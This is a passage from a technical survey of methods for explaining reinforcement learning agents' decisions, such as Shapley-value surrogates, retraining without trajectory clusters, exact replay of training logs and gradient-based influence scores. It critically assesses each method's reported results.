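Suppose an agent balancing a pole sees only the pole's angle and its speed. With neither known, the agent pushes right with an average probability of 0.5. Knowing the angle alone raises this to 0.8, knowing the speed alone raises it to 0.6, and knowing both raises it to 1. The angle adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 0.35. The same calculation gives the speed a credit of 0.15, and the two credits add up to the total change of 0.5. With 16 features there are 65,536 groups of features for every state, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* describes the amount of computation as an obstacle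 to using such explanations.

Li and colleagues compute a list of credits for each state the agent visits and sort the lists into as many clusters as there are actions. They then look for lists about equally far from two cluster centres, where they assume the agent is undecided. Because they stored each list with its state, they can look up the corresponding states and fit a linear formula to them.

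For a deep Q-network that balances a pole on a cart, the formula is

f = −0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018

where x and ẋ are the cart's position and speed, and θ and θ̇ are the pole's angle and the speed at which it turns. The cart moves left if f is positive and right otherwise. If the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right and everything else is zero, f is −0.127, so the cart moves right to get back under the pole. The formulas for three different agents all earned the maximum score of 500 over ten runs. The task is an easy one, though, since VIPER's tiny tree also mastered it.

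In the second task, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The formulas for two of the three agents scored better than the agents themselves, but neither formula can work as printed if the inputs have their usual units. The formula for the agent trained with proximal policy optimization pushes the car left when 0.35x − ẋ − 0.3 is positive. In the standard version of the game, the position x is at most 0.6 and the speed is at most 0.07 in either direction, so the result never rises above −0.02. The car would therefore always push right, and its engine is too weak to climb the hill that way. Li and colleagues may have rescaled the inputs or misprinted a number. An advantage of a readable surrogate is that readers can find such a discrepancy with simple arithmetic.

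Boundary states are nearly the opposite of the states that VIPER weights most heavily. When an agent with two actions is undecided between them, it usually rates them about equally, so a mistake does little harm and VIPER would give the state almost no weight. Boundary states are still useful for fitting a linear formula, which only has to separate the states where the agent takes one action from those where it takes the other. But if the real boundary is curved or broken up, a straight line through it may give the wrong action in states where the choice matters much more.

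Qian and Zhao (2025) point out in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* that this approach can fail when there are more than two actions, because a state may lie near several clusters at once and its position then no longer shows which action it belongs to. They solve this by labeling each boundary state with the action the agent would choose there. But the method finds only one boundary state for each pair of actions. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs, so a surrogate for the whole game depends on just 36 examples.

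*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, November 2026) fits the surrogate to every state the agent visits in 1,000 episodes, no longer selecting boundary states. It uses Shapley values only to describe how much each feature matters. In Ms. Pac-Man, the resulting decision trees earned almost exactly the same return as two of the agents. A third agent always took the same action, so any surrogate could match it. The trees are not easy to understand, however, because they test conditions such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and the features are unnamed outputs of a neural network.

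In Lunar Lander, where the features are physical quantities such as speed and angle, the surrogates' returns varied widely. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's:

| Agent's training method | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimization | 82% | 99% | −258% |
| Advantage actor-critic | 55% | 45% | −599% |
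| Deep Q-network | 46% | 198% | −1,471% |

Linear regression predicts an action's number and rounds it to the nearest whole number. In the standard version of the game, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine, so a surrogate whose prediction falls halfway between left and right fires the main engine. Such errors build up over a run until the craft crashes. Logistic regression avoids this by estimating a separate probability for each action. All three surrogates also learned only from the agent's own runs, a weakness DAgger was designed to fix.

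The two better surrogates of the deep Q-network were the tree, which picked the agent's action in 78% of states, and logistic regression, which picked it in 73%. But logistic regression earned more than four times the tree's return and about twice the agent's. It therefore suits an engineer who wants a better lander, while the tree is slightly more useful to a user who wants to predict this agent's next action.

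## Removing training experience to see whether a decision changes

A surrogate may predict an agent's actions well without showing which experiences led the agent to act that way. To find out, an engineer can delete part of the training data, retrain the agent and check whether the decision changes. For the robot near the staircase, the engineer would delete the records of its steps beside the stairs.

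Deleting records one at a time often reveals nothing. Suppose ten records show a penalty of 2 on the same square, and the robot's estimate for that square starts at 0 and moves halfway towards −2 with each record. After ten records the estimate is −1.998, and after nine it is −1.996. Each record looks irrelevant, although together they account for the whole estimate. Testing every possible group isn't feasible either, because 60 trajectories form more than a billion billion groups and each would need its own training run.

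### Retraining without one group of trajectories

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, cut the number of training runs by grouping similar trajectories first. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and never acts during training. Their method has five steps:

1. **Encode the trajectories.** A neural network trained on sequences turns each observation, action and reward into a list of numbers. The average of these lists represents the trajectory.
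2. **Cluster them.** An algorithm called X-means groups trajectories with similar averages and chooses the number of groups itself.
3. **Summarise the data.** The method adds up the averages and rescales the result into one list for the whole dataset. It computes another such list for the data without each cluster.
4. **Retrain.** For each cluster, the researchers train a new agent on everything else, with the same algorithm, settings and starting weights.
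5. **Attribute the decision.** In the state of interest, the method finds the clusters whose removal changed the action most. If several tie, it picks the one whose removal changed the summary of the data least.

Suppose removing cluster A doesn't change the robot's decision to go down, but removing either B or C makes it go up. If B's removal shifts the summary by 0.1 and C's by 0.4, the method attributes the decision to B. The user then sees a few trajectories from that cluster, three in most of the examples.

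In a small grid world, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, loses 1 for falling into lava, and loses 0.1 for any other move. The researchers sorted 60 trajectories into ten clusters. Removing one cluster changed the agent's action in only 2% to 14% of cases, and the method attributed actions to only three of the clusters. It attributed one move to three trajectories, only one of which passed through the square where the agent stood. The other two could plausibly have influenced the move, because training spreads the effect of a reward back to squares far from where the agent earned it. A search for trajectories near the current state would have missed them.

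The results are harder to interpret in Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine fights enemies and surfaces for oxygen. The researchers cut 717 trajectories into 30-step pieces and found eight clusters. Removing any one cluster changed about 90% to 94% of the agent's actions. Two players choosing at random from the game's 18 actions would differ 94% of the time. If an action changes no matter which cluster is removed, the change is poor evidence that a particular cluster caused the original action.

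The experiment needed a comparison with agents retrained on the full data from different starting weights, or retrained with a random group of trajectories removed. Small differences early in training can grow until two agents act quite differently, even if the missing data had nothing to do with the decision. If the comparison agents also changed 90% of their actions, the attributions would mean very little.

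The tie-break may also have decided many of the Seaquest attributions. Of these, 57% went to the two clusters whose removal changed the summary of the data least, and 12% went to the three whose removal changed it most. The summaries depend only on the data, so the tie-break would favour the same clusters whatever the agent did. This could explain why Deshmukh and colleagues found a similar pattern with a second training algorithm, which they took as a sign of reliability. Their tables also give the same share of changed actions for both algorithms, to four decimal places, in each of the eight clusters. Two separately trained sets of agents are very unlikely to match that closely, so one column may be a copy of the other.

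### What other researchers could reproduce

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tested the main claims of *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* in a reproducibility study of the same name. They found that most of the claims held in the grid world. The original paper illustrated its Seaquest clusters with three behaviours (filling up with oxygen, fighting at the surface, and the submarine bursting), but Abdel Sadek and colleagues recovered only one.

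They also tested the claim that an agent trained on fewer trajectories expects less reward from the starting state. This failed in HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, and in Q\*bert, another Atari game. Their training runs were short, so their agents may not have learned enough for the missing data to matter. But the original results already contained exceptions:

| Task | Value with all data | Largest fall after removing one cluster | Values that rose after removal |
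|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 86.0 | to 3.0 | 87.3, 89.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 131.5 | to 83.6 | 133.5, 135.7, 138.8 |

The large falls suggest that some clusters contain something essential. In HalfCheetah, the biggest fall followed the removal of a cluster of long forward strides. An agent may do better without its worst examples, so the rises don't refute the method. A decision can also change while the value stays the same, so a fall in value isn't a good test of attribution. In Seaquest, the two clusters whose removal raised the value received 57% of the attributions.

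Both teams asked people which trajectory best explained an agent's move in the grid world. Deshmukh and colleagues' 10 participants chose an attributed trajectory 70% of the time, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues' 20 participants did so about 72.5% of the time. Two of the four trajectories shown were attributed, so random guessing would select one 50% of the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues judged this too little evidence that people can identify the trajectories behind a decision.

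A larger study of this kind still wouldn't show whether the attributions are correct, because people choose what looks plausible and the real cause may look implausible. Deshmukh and colleagues took the 70% as a sign that their method agrees with human understanding and the other 30% as a sign that people need such a method, so almost any result would have counted in the method's favour. In a second task, participants marked every trajectory they considered relevant. Nine of the ten chose one of the two attributed trajectories, but participants chose the other attributed trajectory about as often as a random one.

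Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) reported more favourable results in a second reproduction, *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*. Their experiments supported the method's effectiveness, but their user study suggests that people find the explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments, where people most need them.

### Shorter behaviours and competing goals

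A trajectory may contain several behaviours, so naming a whole trajectory can leave it unclear which part matters. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) divides trajectories where the behaviour changes. A neural network replaces each step with the closest entry in a list of 16 or 128 codes, which it learns by predicting the states that follow. The method links codes into a graph according to how often one follows another and how far apart they are, then splits the graph into groups that each represent a behaviour.

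In Seaquest, this gave ten behaviours, including "filling oxygen", "moving left" and "agent killed". Three had the label "exploration variety", which would tell a user little. For each behaviour, the researchers train a model to imitate only the steps in that group. To explain an action, they find the imitation model that comes closest to choosing it. In the published version, Rishav and colleagues report that their method has better fidelity and more coherent clusters than methods that attribute decisions to whole trajectories, and that people preferred it.

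The explanations are more specific, but they no longer show what caused a decision, because the method never removes any training experience. It finds recorded behaviour that resembles the action. When the robot at the wall moves down, the closest match is walking the lower route. The penalties beside the stairs come from runs in which the robot went up, so a search for similar actions would probably never select them, even though they are the reason it moves down.

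*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) applies the same removal test to agents that balance two goals. The user gives each goal a weight, such as 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for saving energy. TREX runs the trained agent for 25 episodes, cuts the runs into 20-step segments and clusters them. It then trains one student agent on all the segments and, for each cluster, another student on all the segments outside that cluster, and compares how well the students meet each goal.

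For the running robot with equal weights, the results form a clear pattern:

| Training data for the student | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

In cluster 0 the robot takes small, slow hops, and in cluster 2 it takes long strides. A student trained without the hops runs faster and uses more energy, while one trained without the strides runs slower and uses less. This shows a user which movements serve which goal. When speed had a weight of 0.75, however, removing any of the six clusters changed neither return by more than 5%. As with the ten records of one penalty, the remaining segments may have made up for the missing ones.

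TREX removes behaviour from recordings of the finished agent and leaves unchanged the different dataset the agent learned from. The test therefore shows what a student needs to imitate the agent, but does not directly show which experiences shaped the agent. The student can also be a poor copy. In a swimming-robot task with a weight of 0.75 on saving energy, the agent scored 51.3 for speed, while the student trained on all the agent's segments scored 69.8. Removing one cluster lowered the student's score to 50.3, closer to the agent's. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations depend on how closely the student follows the agent.

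### Replaying a training log exactly

If the agent stores its values in a table, retraining alone won't change its decisions. Each Q-learning update is simple arithmetic on one table entry, so an engineer who saved the starting table, the records and the learning rates can repeat every update in order and get exactly the same agent. Repeating the updates without some of the records then gives the exact effect of those records on the final table.

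Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, did this for a simulated car. They call a record a "bad experience" if it contains a safety or task event, such as leaving the road or touching the edge of the lane. They replay the log in three ways:

- **FULL** repeats every update and reproduces the trained agent.
- **SKIP** leaves out the updates from bad experiences.
- **NEUTRALIZE** keeps those updates but removes the penalty for the event. If the car left the road, the run still ends there.

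The robot near the staircase shows why both edits are useful. NEUTRALIZE removes the penalties by the stairs, so the robot goes up. SKIP removes the only records that connect the upper route to the goal, so the reward can't spread back through the gap. The upper route keeps its starting value of 0, and the robot still goes down. An engineer who tried only SKIP would wrongly conclude that the stairs had nothing to do with the decision.

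Skipping can also mislead in the other direction. In a standard puzzle where an agent walks beside a cliff, every step has a negative reward, so an action with no records looks better than any action the agent has tried. After SKIP, the value of stepping off the cliff stays at 0, compared with −109.17 in the trained agent, and the agent falls repeatedly until time runs out. After NEUTRALIZE, the agent still walks safely, so it doesn't need the penalty for falling to avoid the cliff.

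The car drives a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Every fifth of a second it chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. It sees only seven coarse features, such as its speed and its distance from the centre of the lane, which keeps the table small enough to fill. It earns a reward for each metre of progress, pays 1 for a minor hazard and 100 for leaving the road. Irfan and colleagues trained it in six stages, from a straight road to the full task, and tested each version of the agent from 40 new starting positions. The table shows how often it reached the goal:

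| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the full task, the car could not reach the goal without its bad experiences. In the loop and pedestrian stages, it did worse with unpenalised bad experiences than with none. This makes sense because a car that cuts a corner still makes progress, so without the penalty it learns to cut corners. In the other three stages, neither removing the bad experiences nor removing their penalties made much difference.

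The number of dropped updates could explain some of the collapse in the full task. SKIP dropped 22% of the updates there, and Irfan and colleagues didn't test the effect of dropping the same number of ordinary updates. The number alone is unlikely to explain all of the collapse, since SKIP dropped 25% of the updates in the turn stage and 32% in the parked-vehicle stage without doing any harm, although those tasks are easier.

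### One road departure

To explain single decisions, Irfan and colleagues looked at starting positions from which FULL reached the goal but an edited agent failed. Among the edited agent's last ten decisions, which cover two seconds, they found the latest one where FULL would have acted differently. They then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences they could skip or neutralise to change FULL's choice. After merging duplicates, they had 47 decisions. For 46 of them, skipping or neutralising a group made FULL choose the same action as the failing agent. These groups had a median size of one record.

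In one of these decisions, the trained car brakes and steers left, while the failing agent accelerates straight ahead. The search found one record, from episode 435, in which the car had gone straight from the same state and left the road. That record lowered the value of going straight from 41.65 to 32.53. A single record can have this effect because the penalty, −100, is so large. A learning rate of 0.064 would be enough, since 0.064 × (−100 − 41.65) is about −9.1.

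| What happens to the record | Value of braking left minus value of going straight | The car's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 6.14 | brake left |
| Kept without its penalty | 0.48 | brake left |
| Skipped | −1.49 | go straight |

The record shifts the margin by 7.63, of which 5.66 comes from the penalty and 1.97 from the rest of the record. The 1.97 arises mainly because leaving the road ends the run and with it any further reward. The car would therefore still have braked without the penalty, but only just. The value of going straight drops by 9.12, which is more than the shift in the margin. If all these figures come from the finished tables, the record must also have lowered the value of braking left by 1.49, perhaps through later states that the two actions share.

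This answer points an engineer to a specific episode, action and event, which is unusually concrete. The engineer can look up the record and decide whether the car learned the right lesson from it. In 29 of the 46 cases, the group consisted of earlier attempts at the same action in the same state. In 15 others, the bad experiences occurred in the state that action leads to. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also trace decisions to penalties, but they train a separate predictor for each source of reward.

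The figure of 46 out of 47 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search keeps trying groups until one works and many of the car's choices in the full task were close to ties. Over a set of test drives, the median gap between the values of its two best actions was 0.009, so removing almost any relevant record could have changed some of those choices. In four of the 47 decisions, the two actions had exactly equal values, and the choice depended on their order in the list. In five, the agent had never updated the value of the action it preferred.

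Two further checks give mixed support. Removing the same number of bad experiences from elsewhere never changed the decision, but this was expected because in a table most records don't affect the entries in question. A harder test, removing ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same state, changed the decision in 6 of the 26 cases where such records existed, so the bad experiences weren't always the only cause.

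Irfan and colleagues also tested whether the explained decisions affected the outcome of a drive. They let a failing agent drive up to the explained decision and then gave FULL control. FULL reached the goal in three of nine valid runs, while the agent trained without the explaining group failed in all nine. In the six runs where FULL failed, the car was only one to four steps from leaving the road, so even the right action came too late. The method had explained a real difference between the two agents there, but the mistake that caused the failure had happened earlier. On its own, FULL passed through the explained state in only 38 of 140 cases, so many of the explanations concern situations that a passenger would seldom see.

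The results come from one training run, and another run might depend on quite different records. Replay also keeps the rest of the log fixed. A car that had never been penalized for leaving the road would have explored differently and collected other records, and the human-written program that taught it would have stepped in at other moments. Replay shows what the agent would have learned from an edited log, not how it would have learned to drive without those experiences. This problem doesn't affect the offline agents that Deshmukh and colleagues studied, which never collect their own data.

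D'BEAST works only for tabular reinforcement learning. With a deep network, replaying all of training for each question would be slow, so researchers estimate influence from gradients instead. They can check these estimates against the exact results from tabular methods.

### Letting experts inspect the most influential records

A record can have a large effect because it is wrong. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for such records in medical data. Their question is how well a treatment policy would work, and testing it on patients could be dangerous. They estimate its value from records of what doctors did under their own policies, which is called off-policy evaluation. The influence of record j is the change in that estimate when the record is missing:

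Iⱼ = v̂₋ⱼ − v̂

Here v̂ is the estimate from all the data, and v̂₋ⱼ is the estimate without record j. Gottesman and colleagues flag a record if removing it changes the estimate by more than 5%.

Recomputing the estimate thousands of times would be slow, but for some estimators an exact formula avoids it. In their main experiments, the researchers estimate the value of a treatment in a given state by averaging the outcomes of similar records. Removing record j from a group of N changes the average by

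[ q̂ − (rⱼ + γ q̂′ⱼ) ] / (N − 1)

where q̂ is the average, rⱼ is the record's reward, and q̂′ⱼ is the estimated value of what follows. Suppose three similar patients have outcomes of −1 and a fourth has −9. The average is −3, and removing the fourth patient raises it by (−3 + 9)/3 = 2, to −1. If 39 patients had outcomes of −1, removing the one with −9 would raise the average by only 0.2. The change then spreads to earlier states that lead to this one, and the formula for the full influence adds up these effects.

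A record is therefore influential if it has few similar neighbours, its outcome is unusual, and the policy would lead to the situation it records. Because the method removes one record at a time, it can miss two similar errors. If there were a second patient at −9, removing either one would leave the other in the average.

The researchers illustrated the possible conclusions with a tumour-growth simulator, where they knew the policy's true value. The policy gave chemotherapy for 15 months and then stopped.

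| What the method flagged | Sensible conclusion | Actual error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The estimate looks reliable | under 1% |
| A sequence that ends where no similar records exist | There is too little data | 38% |
| Several typical responses to treatment | An expert can accept the estimate | 8% |
| Several very unusual responses | An expert should reject the estimate | 23% |

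In the second case, the method can reject the estimate without an expert, because the data contain nothing close to what the policy would do next. The other flagged cases need someone who knows how patients normally respond. These four examples were chosen, so they show how the diagnosis works but not how often it is right. Gottesman and colleagues also found that different ways of estimating the same policy's value were sensitive to different patients.

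They then used real records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy was to give the treatment that doctors had most often given in the 50 most similar cases. The method flagged six of the 6,863 records, few enough for an intensive-care doctor to review by hand.

One flagged record, which changed the estimate by 29%, showed a sudden, untreated drop in blood pressure. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable blood pressure before and after. The doctor concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief, clinically unimportant drop. In another record, a patient's condition worsened suddenly but treatment began only at the next time step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. The researchers replaced the low reading with the patient's last normal value and moved the late treatments one step earlier. Neither record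 was flagged again.

This helps engineers in practice because two probable errors among thousands of records had distorted the estimate, and a person could find them in minutes. The later check doesn't prove that the corrections were right, because replacing an unusual value with a typical one usually reduces a record's influence, whether or not the original value was an error. If the patient's blood pressure really did drop briefly, the researchers removed a true observation. Confirming whether it dropped would require an independent source, such as the monitor's own recording.

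## Tracing one round of training to its most influential records

Retraining and exact replay are too slow for most deep networks, so *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates each record's influence from gradients. The method is meant mainly to help engineers find which experience most helps or harms the agent at its current stage of training, so that they can remove the harmful part.

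### Why the method covers only one round

Most data attribution methods assume a fixed dataset, but an agent that learns online collects its own data. As with the simulated car, changing one record would change which records the agent collects later, so a record affects the final agent through both the network's weights and the later data. The effect through later data is hard to calculate because the agent picks its actions partly at random, and a random draw has no gradient. Hu and colleagues warn that the errors from ignoring this effect may grow exponentially over many rounds.

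They avoid the problem by attributing behaviour only within a single round of proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the agent acts with its current policy and stores the results, 2,048 records in most of their experiments. PPO then updates the network by going over those records ten times in small batches before the agent collects new ones. Because the data don't change during the update, they can use a method for fixed datasets.

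PPO gives each record an advantage estimate, Â(s,a), which measures how much better the action is than the agent's average in that state. If the robot goes up and down equally often, its average value in front of the wall is about 4.9. Going down is worth 5.90, an advantage of about +1, and going up is worth 3.87, an advantage of about −1. PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, but its formula adds nothing for moving a probability more than about 20% in one round. The estimates come from a few runs and a network that predicts future reward, so some are wrong.

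### Scoring a record

The engineer first chooses a target, which is a number that depends on the network's weights θ. Hu and colleagues offer two:

f_action(θ) = log π(a|s)

f_return(θ) = average of log π(a|s) × Â(s,a) over the round's records

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The action target helps explain why the agent takes a particular action in a particular state. The return target is a proxy for total reward, which varies too much from run to run to use directly. The return target rises as the agent becomes more likely to take actions that are better than average.

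The score adapts TracIn, a method from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. TracIn follows how a model's error on a test case changes each time training uses a given example. For record zᵢ, Hu and colleagues compute

Iᵢ = Σⱼ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇L(θⱼ, zᵢ)

where the sum covers every update j in the round that used the record, and L is the quantity PPO tries to increase. A gradient (∇) lists how quickly something changes as each weight increases. The dot product multiplies matching entries of two gradients and adds the results.

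Suppose the network has two weights and the target's gradient is (1, 2). Record A has gradient (2, 1) and scores 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. Record B has gradient (−1, −1) and scores −3. Training on A moves the weights in a direction that raises the target, so A helps, while training on B lowers the target and does harm.

At the start of a round, the return target's gradient is the average of all the records' gradients, so a record's score measures how well its gradient agrees with the rest. If the round contained A, B and a third record with the gradient (2, 6), the average would be (1, 2), and B would be the record whose gradient opposes the others.

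### What the harmful records have in common

Hu and colleagues examined the lowest-scoring records in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent must cross a small grid of ice without falling into holes. They compared each advantage estimate with a second one, averaged over all recorded visits to the same state and action. Many of the harmful records had estimates with a large error and the wrong sign, such as a positive value for moving away from the goal or a negative value for moving closer.

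Agreement between records helps explain this result. Errors in individual advantages partly cancel in the average, so a record with a badly wrong advantage tends to oppose that average. But the majority can be wrong. If nine records overrate the upper route and one correctly shows that it is bad, the correct record gets the negative score. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can be unreliable when ordinary training isn't improving the agent. In one round of a driving task, ordinary training made the agent worse, and removing the low-scoring records reduced its reward further.

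To test whether wrong advantages account for all of the harm, they also removed records on that basis alone. In FrozenLake this worked about as well as using the influence scores. In MiniGrid, a navigation game with many more states, it did no better than ordinary training and sometimes worse. The second estimates may have been too noisy there because the agent seldom visits the same state twice, or the gradients may capture other kinds of harm. The diagnosis is convincing for FrozenLake but less certain for larger games.

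### How a driving agent learns to slow down

With the action target, an engineer can follow one behaviour as it develops. Hu and colleagues chose an agent on a simulated highway that learns to slow down when it is close behind another vehicle. The most influential records changed over the course of training:

- **Early on**, they were records in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, in almost any traffic situation.
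- **Later**, they came mostly from situations like the target one, with a vehicle just ahead.
- **Near the end**, most scores were close to zero and the top records showed little pattern.

To measure the change, the researchers calculated how much scores differ between similar situations:

roughness = Σ wᵢⱼ (Ĩᵢ − Ĩⱼ)² / Σ wᵢⱼ

The weight wᵢⱼ is larger when two records come from similar situations, and Ĩ is a score divided by the largest score in the round. Two similar records with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a squared difference of 0.64, while scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.01. Roughness was high at first, fell sharply as similar situations began to receive similar scores, and then stayed low. The researchers found the same pattern in Acrobot, where an agent swings up a jointed arm.

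How useful the records are as an explanation depends on when in training they are traced. Early on, the method may select a record from an empty road to explain why the agent slows down behind a car. That record may have changed the behaviour, because an inexperienced network doesn't yet distinguish the two situations, but it would baffle a user. Tracing after training has finished doesn't help either, because the scores shrink once the agent has learned the behaviour. When an action's probability is 0.5, the gradient of its log probability with respect to the network's output for that action is 0.5, but at a probability of 0.99 it is only 0.01. The engineer therefore needs to have saved the records and network from earlier rounds.

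### Filtering out the harmful records

Hu and colleagues used the return score to filter training records. After each round of data collection, the filter scores every record and removes some of those with negative scores. The agent trains on the rest, then collects the next batch. To save time, the filter calculates the gradients only once per round, before the first update.

Across six standard tasks, the filter reduced the number of rounds needed to match ordinary training by 20% to 67%. Removing a similar number of random records made training worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using less data. It does depend on how many of the negative records the filter removes. The table shows the average reduction in rounds for four of the tasks:

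| Share of negative records removed | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 24% | 29% | 68% | 28% |
| 25% | 31% | 35% | 60% | 23% |
| 50% | 34% | 37% | 67% | 10% |
| 100% | 33% | 35% | 75% | 9% |

In Lunar Lander, removing every record with a negative score lost most of the benefit. This is probably because a record's effect depends on which others remain, so the effect of removing a group isn't the sum of its scores. The researchers chose what share to remove for each task after comparing several, so the main reported figures are somewhat optimistic for an engineer with a new task and no time to experiment.

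They then applied the filter to GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which they trained to produce less toxic text. Each record was a prompt with the model's continuation, and a toxicity detector supplied the reward. The filter removed about half the data, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. Filtered training also reached a higher reward than ordinary training in slightly less than half as many rounds, so the total time fell about fourfold.

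A model can learn to score well on one toxicity detector without becoming less toxic, so Hu and colleagues checked the results with a second detector. However, that detector's name and publisher suggest that it is meant for Danish, while the test prompts are English comments from Wikipedia. The time saving is clear, but this check is weak evidence that the text became less toxic.

### Does the score predict the effect of removal?

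A filter can work even if many of its scores are wrong, as long as the records it removes are worse on average than those it keeps. An explanation that names one record, however, has to be right about that record. Hu and colleagues say their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, so an engineer can't infer from a score of −3 what the agent would have done without the record.

One reason is the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the ideal form of TracIn unrealistically assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time. Many deep networks train with Adam, which takes smaller steps for weights that have recently had large gradients. If the target is (1, 2), a record with the gradient (3, −1) scores 1 and looks helpful. But if Adam shrinks the first weight's step to a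 tenth, the weights actually change in the direction (0.3, −1), and the score becomes −1.7. Hu and colleagues used plain gradient descent in five of the six standard tasks, but trained the walking robot and the language model with Adam.

The restriction to one round is another reason, and several of the same researchers returned to it a year later in *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). *RL-IF* defines a record's influence as how the final agent would have differed if the record had been left out of one update and all later training, including data collection, had continued from there. Its formula estimates this effect by following the small change in the weights through each later update. In Lunar Lander, the researchers found records that looked harmful within one round but helped in the long run by stabilising the craft. Scores from a single round also tended to overrate records from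 late in a run.

To check their estimates, they removed groups of records, retrained for two rounds with newly collected data, and compared the real effects with the predicted ones. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the scores put the groups in exactly the right order, and 0 that they were no better than chance:

| Method | Ant (four-legged robot) | HalfCheetah (running robot) |
|---|---|---|
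| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, weights only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, weights and later data | 0.19 | 0.22 |

TracIn barely predicted the effect of removing the records, and the new method's predictions were better but still weak. Some of the gap between predicted and actual effects may be noise, since two training runs on the same records can differ by chance. Including the effect on later data made almost no difference, but with only two rounds, a removed record could change data collection only once. Liu and colleagues do not determine when this effect becomes important.

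They also built a filter called RINSE. It trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records by their effect on the resulting agent, and then repeats those rounds without the most harmful records. The next table compares RINSE with Hu and colleagues' filter. Each figure is a percentage of what ordinary PPO needs to reach the same performance.

| Task | Data, one-round filter | Data, RINSE | Time, one-round filter | Time, RINSE |
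|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86% | 75% | 110% | 103% |
| Lunar Lander | 53% | 50% | 76% | 90% |
| Walking robot | 75% | 47% | 95% | 68% |
| FrozenLake | 64% | 54% | 133% | 116% |

Both filters reduced the data needed in all these tasks, but neither always saved time. In a detoxification run on the same language model, RINSE was more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as the one-round filter. If the ratios are close to three and two, the one-round filter was about 1.5 times as fast as ordinary training, well short of the earlier fourfold saving. The two studies used different versions of PPO and measured speed differently, so this isn't a failed replication, but the gap suggests that the saving depends heavily on the set-up.

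### Keeping part of the network away from each record

Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, estimate influence without using gradients or retraining the agent. Their agent combines the outputs of 20 small networks, and each group of records trains only a random half or so of them. To estimate a group's influence, the researchers switch off the networks that trained on it and measure how the others perform.

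They had planned to do this for single records but found that a single record had negligible influence on performance, so they used groups of 5,000. This is consistent with the work of Hu and colleagues, who rank records within a single round and remove many at once. But it means that "this record caused the behaviour" will rarely be true of a deep agent trained on a million records. For a simulated humanoid, the estimates took about a day, whereas retraining without each group would have taken an estimated 462 days.

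Hiraoka and colleagues also used the method to repair the two worst of ten training runs for Hopper, a one-legged robot, by switching off the networks that had trained on the most harmful group of records. The average return rose from about 1,000 to over 3,000. Some of the harmful records showed the robot stumbling or falling. However, they picked the best-performing selection from many, which could raise the return even if the choice of records made no difference. Comparing it with the best of an equal number of random selections would show how much of the gain came from the records.

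In another test, Hiraoka and colleagues planted 5,000 records whose rewards they had reversed and multiplied by 100. In most tasks, the method correctly showed that these records strongly influenced the agent's value estimates. But it also rated them as helpful for the accuracy of those estimates, and rated some later, genuine records as harmful. An engineer who relied on that measure would have kept the corrupted records and deleted good ones. The researchers suspect that the planted records had interfered with learning from the others.

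The networks are also not fully separate. Two random selections overlap by about half, so switching off one group's networks removes part of what the agent learned from other groups. The remaining networks may have learned from value estimates that the switched-off networks contributed to, and from data that the whole agent collected. Training this way also changes how the agent learns, so the results may not apply to an ordinary agent.

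### Finding what taught a language model a behaviour

Most work on language models uses influence to choose training data. *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how important each training example is. *GradAlign* (2026) ranks training problems by how closely their gradients align with those of a separate validation set. In October 2025, *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* still described using influence functions to select data for this kind of training as an open question.

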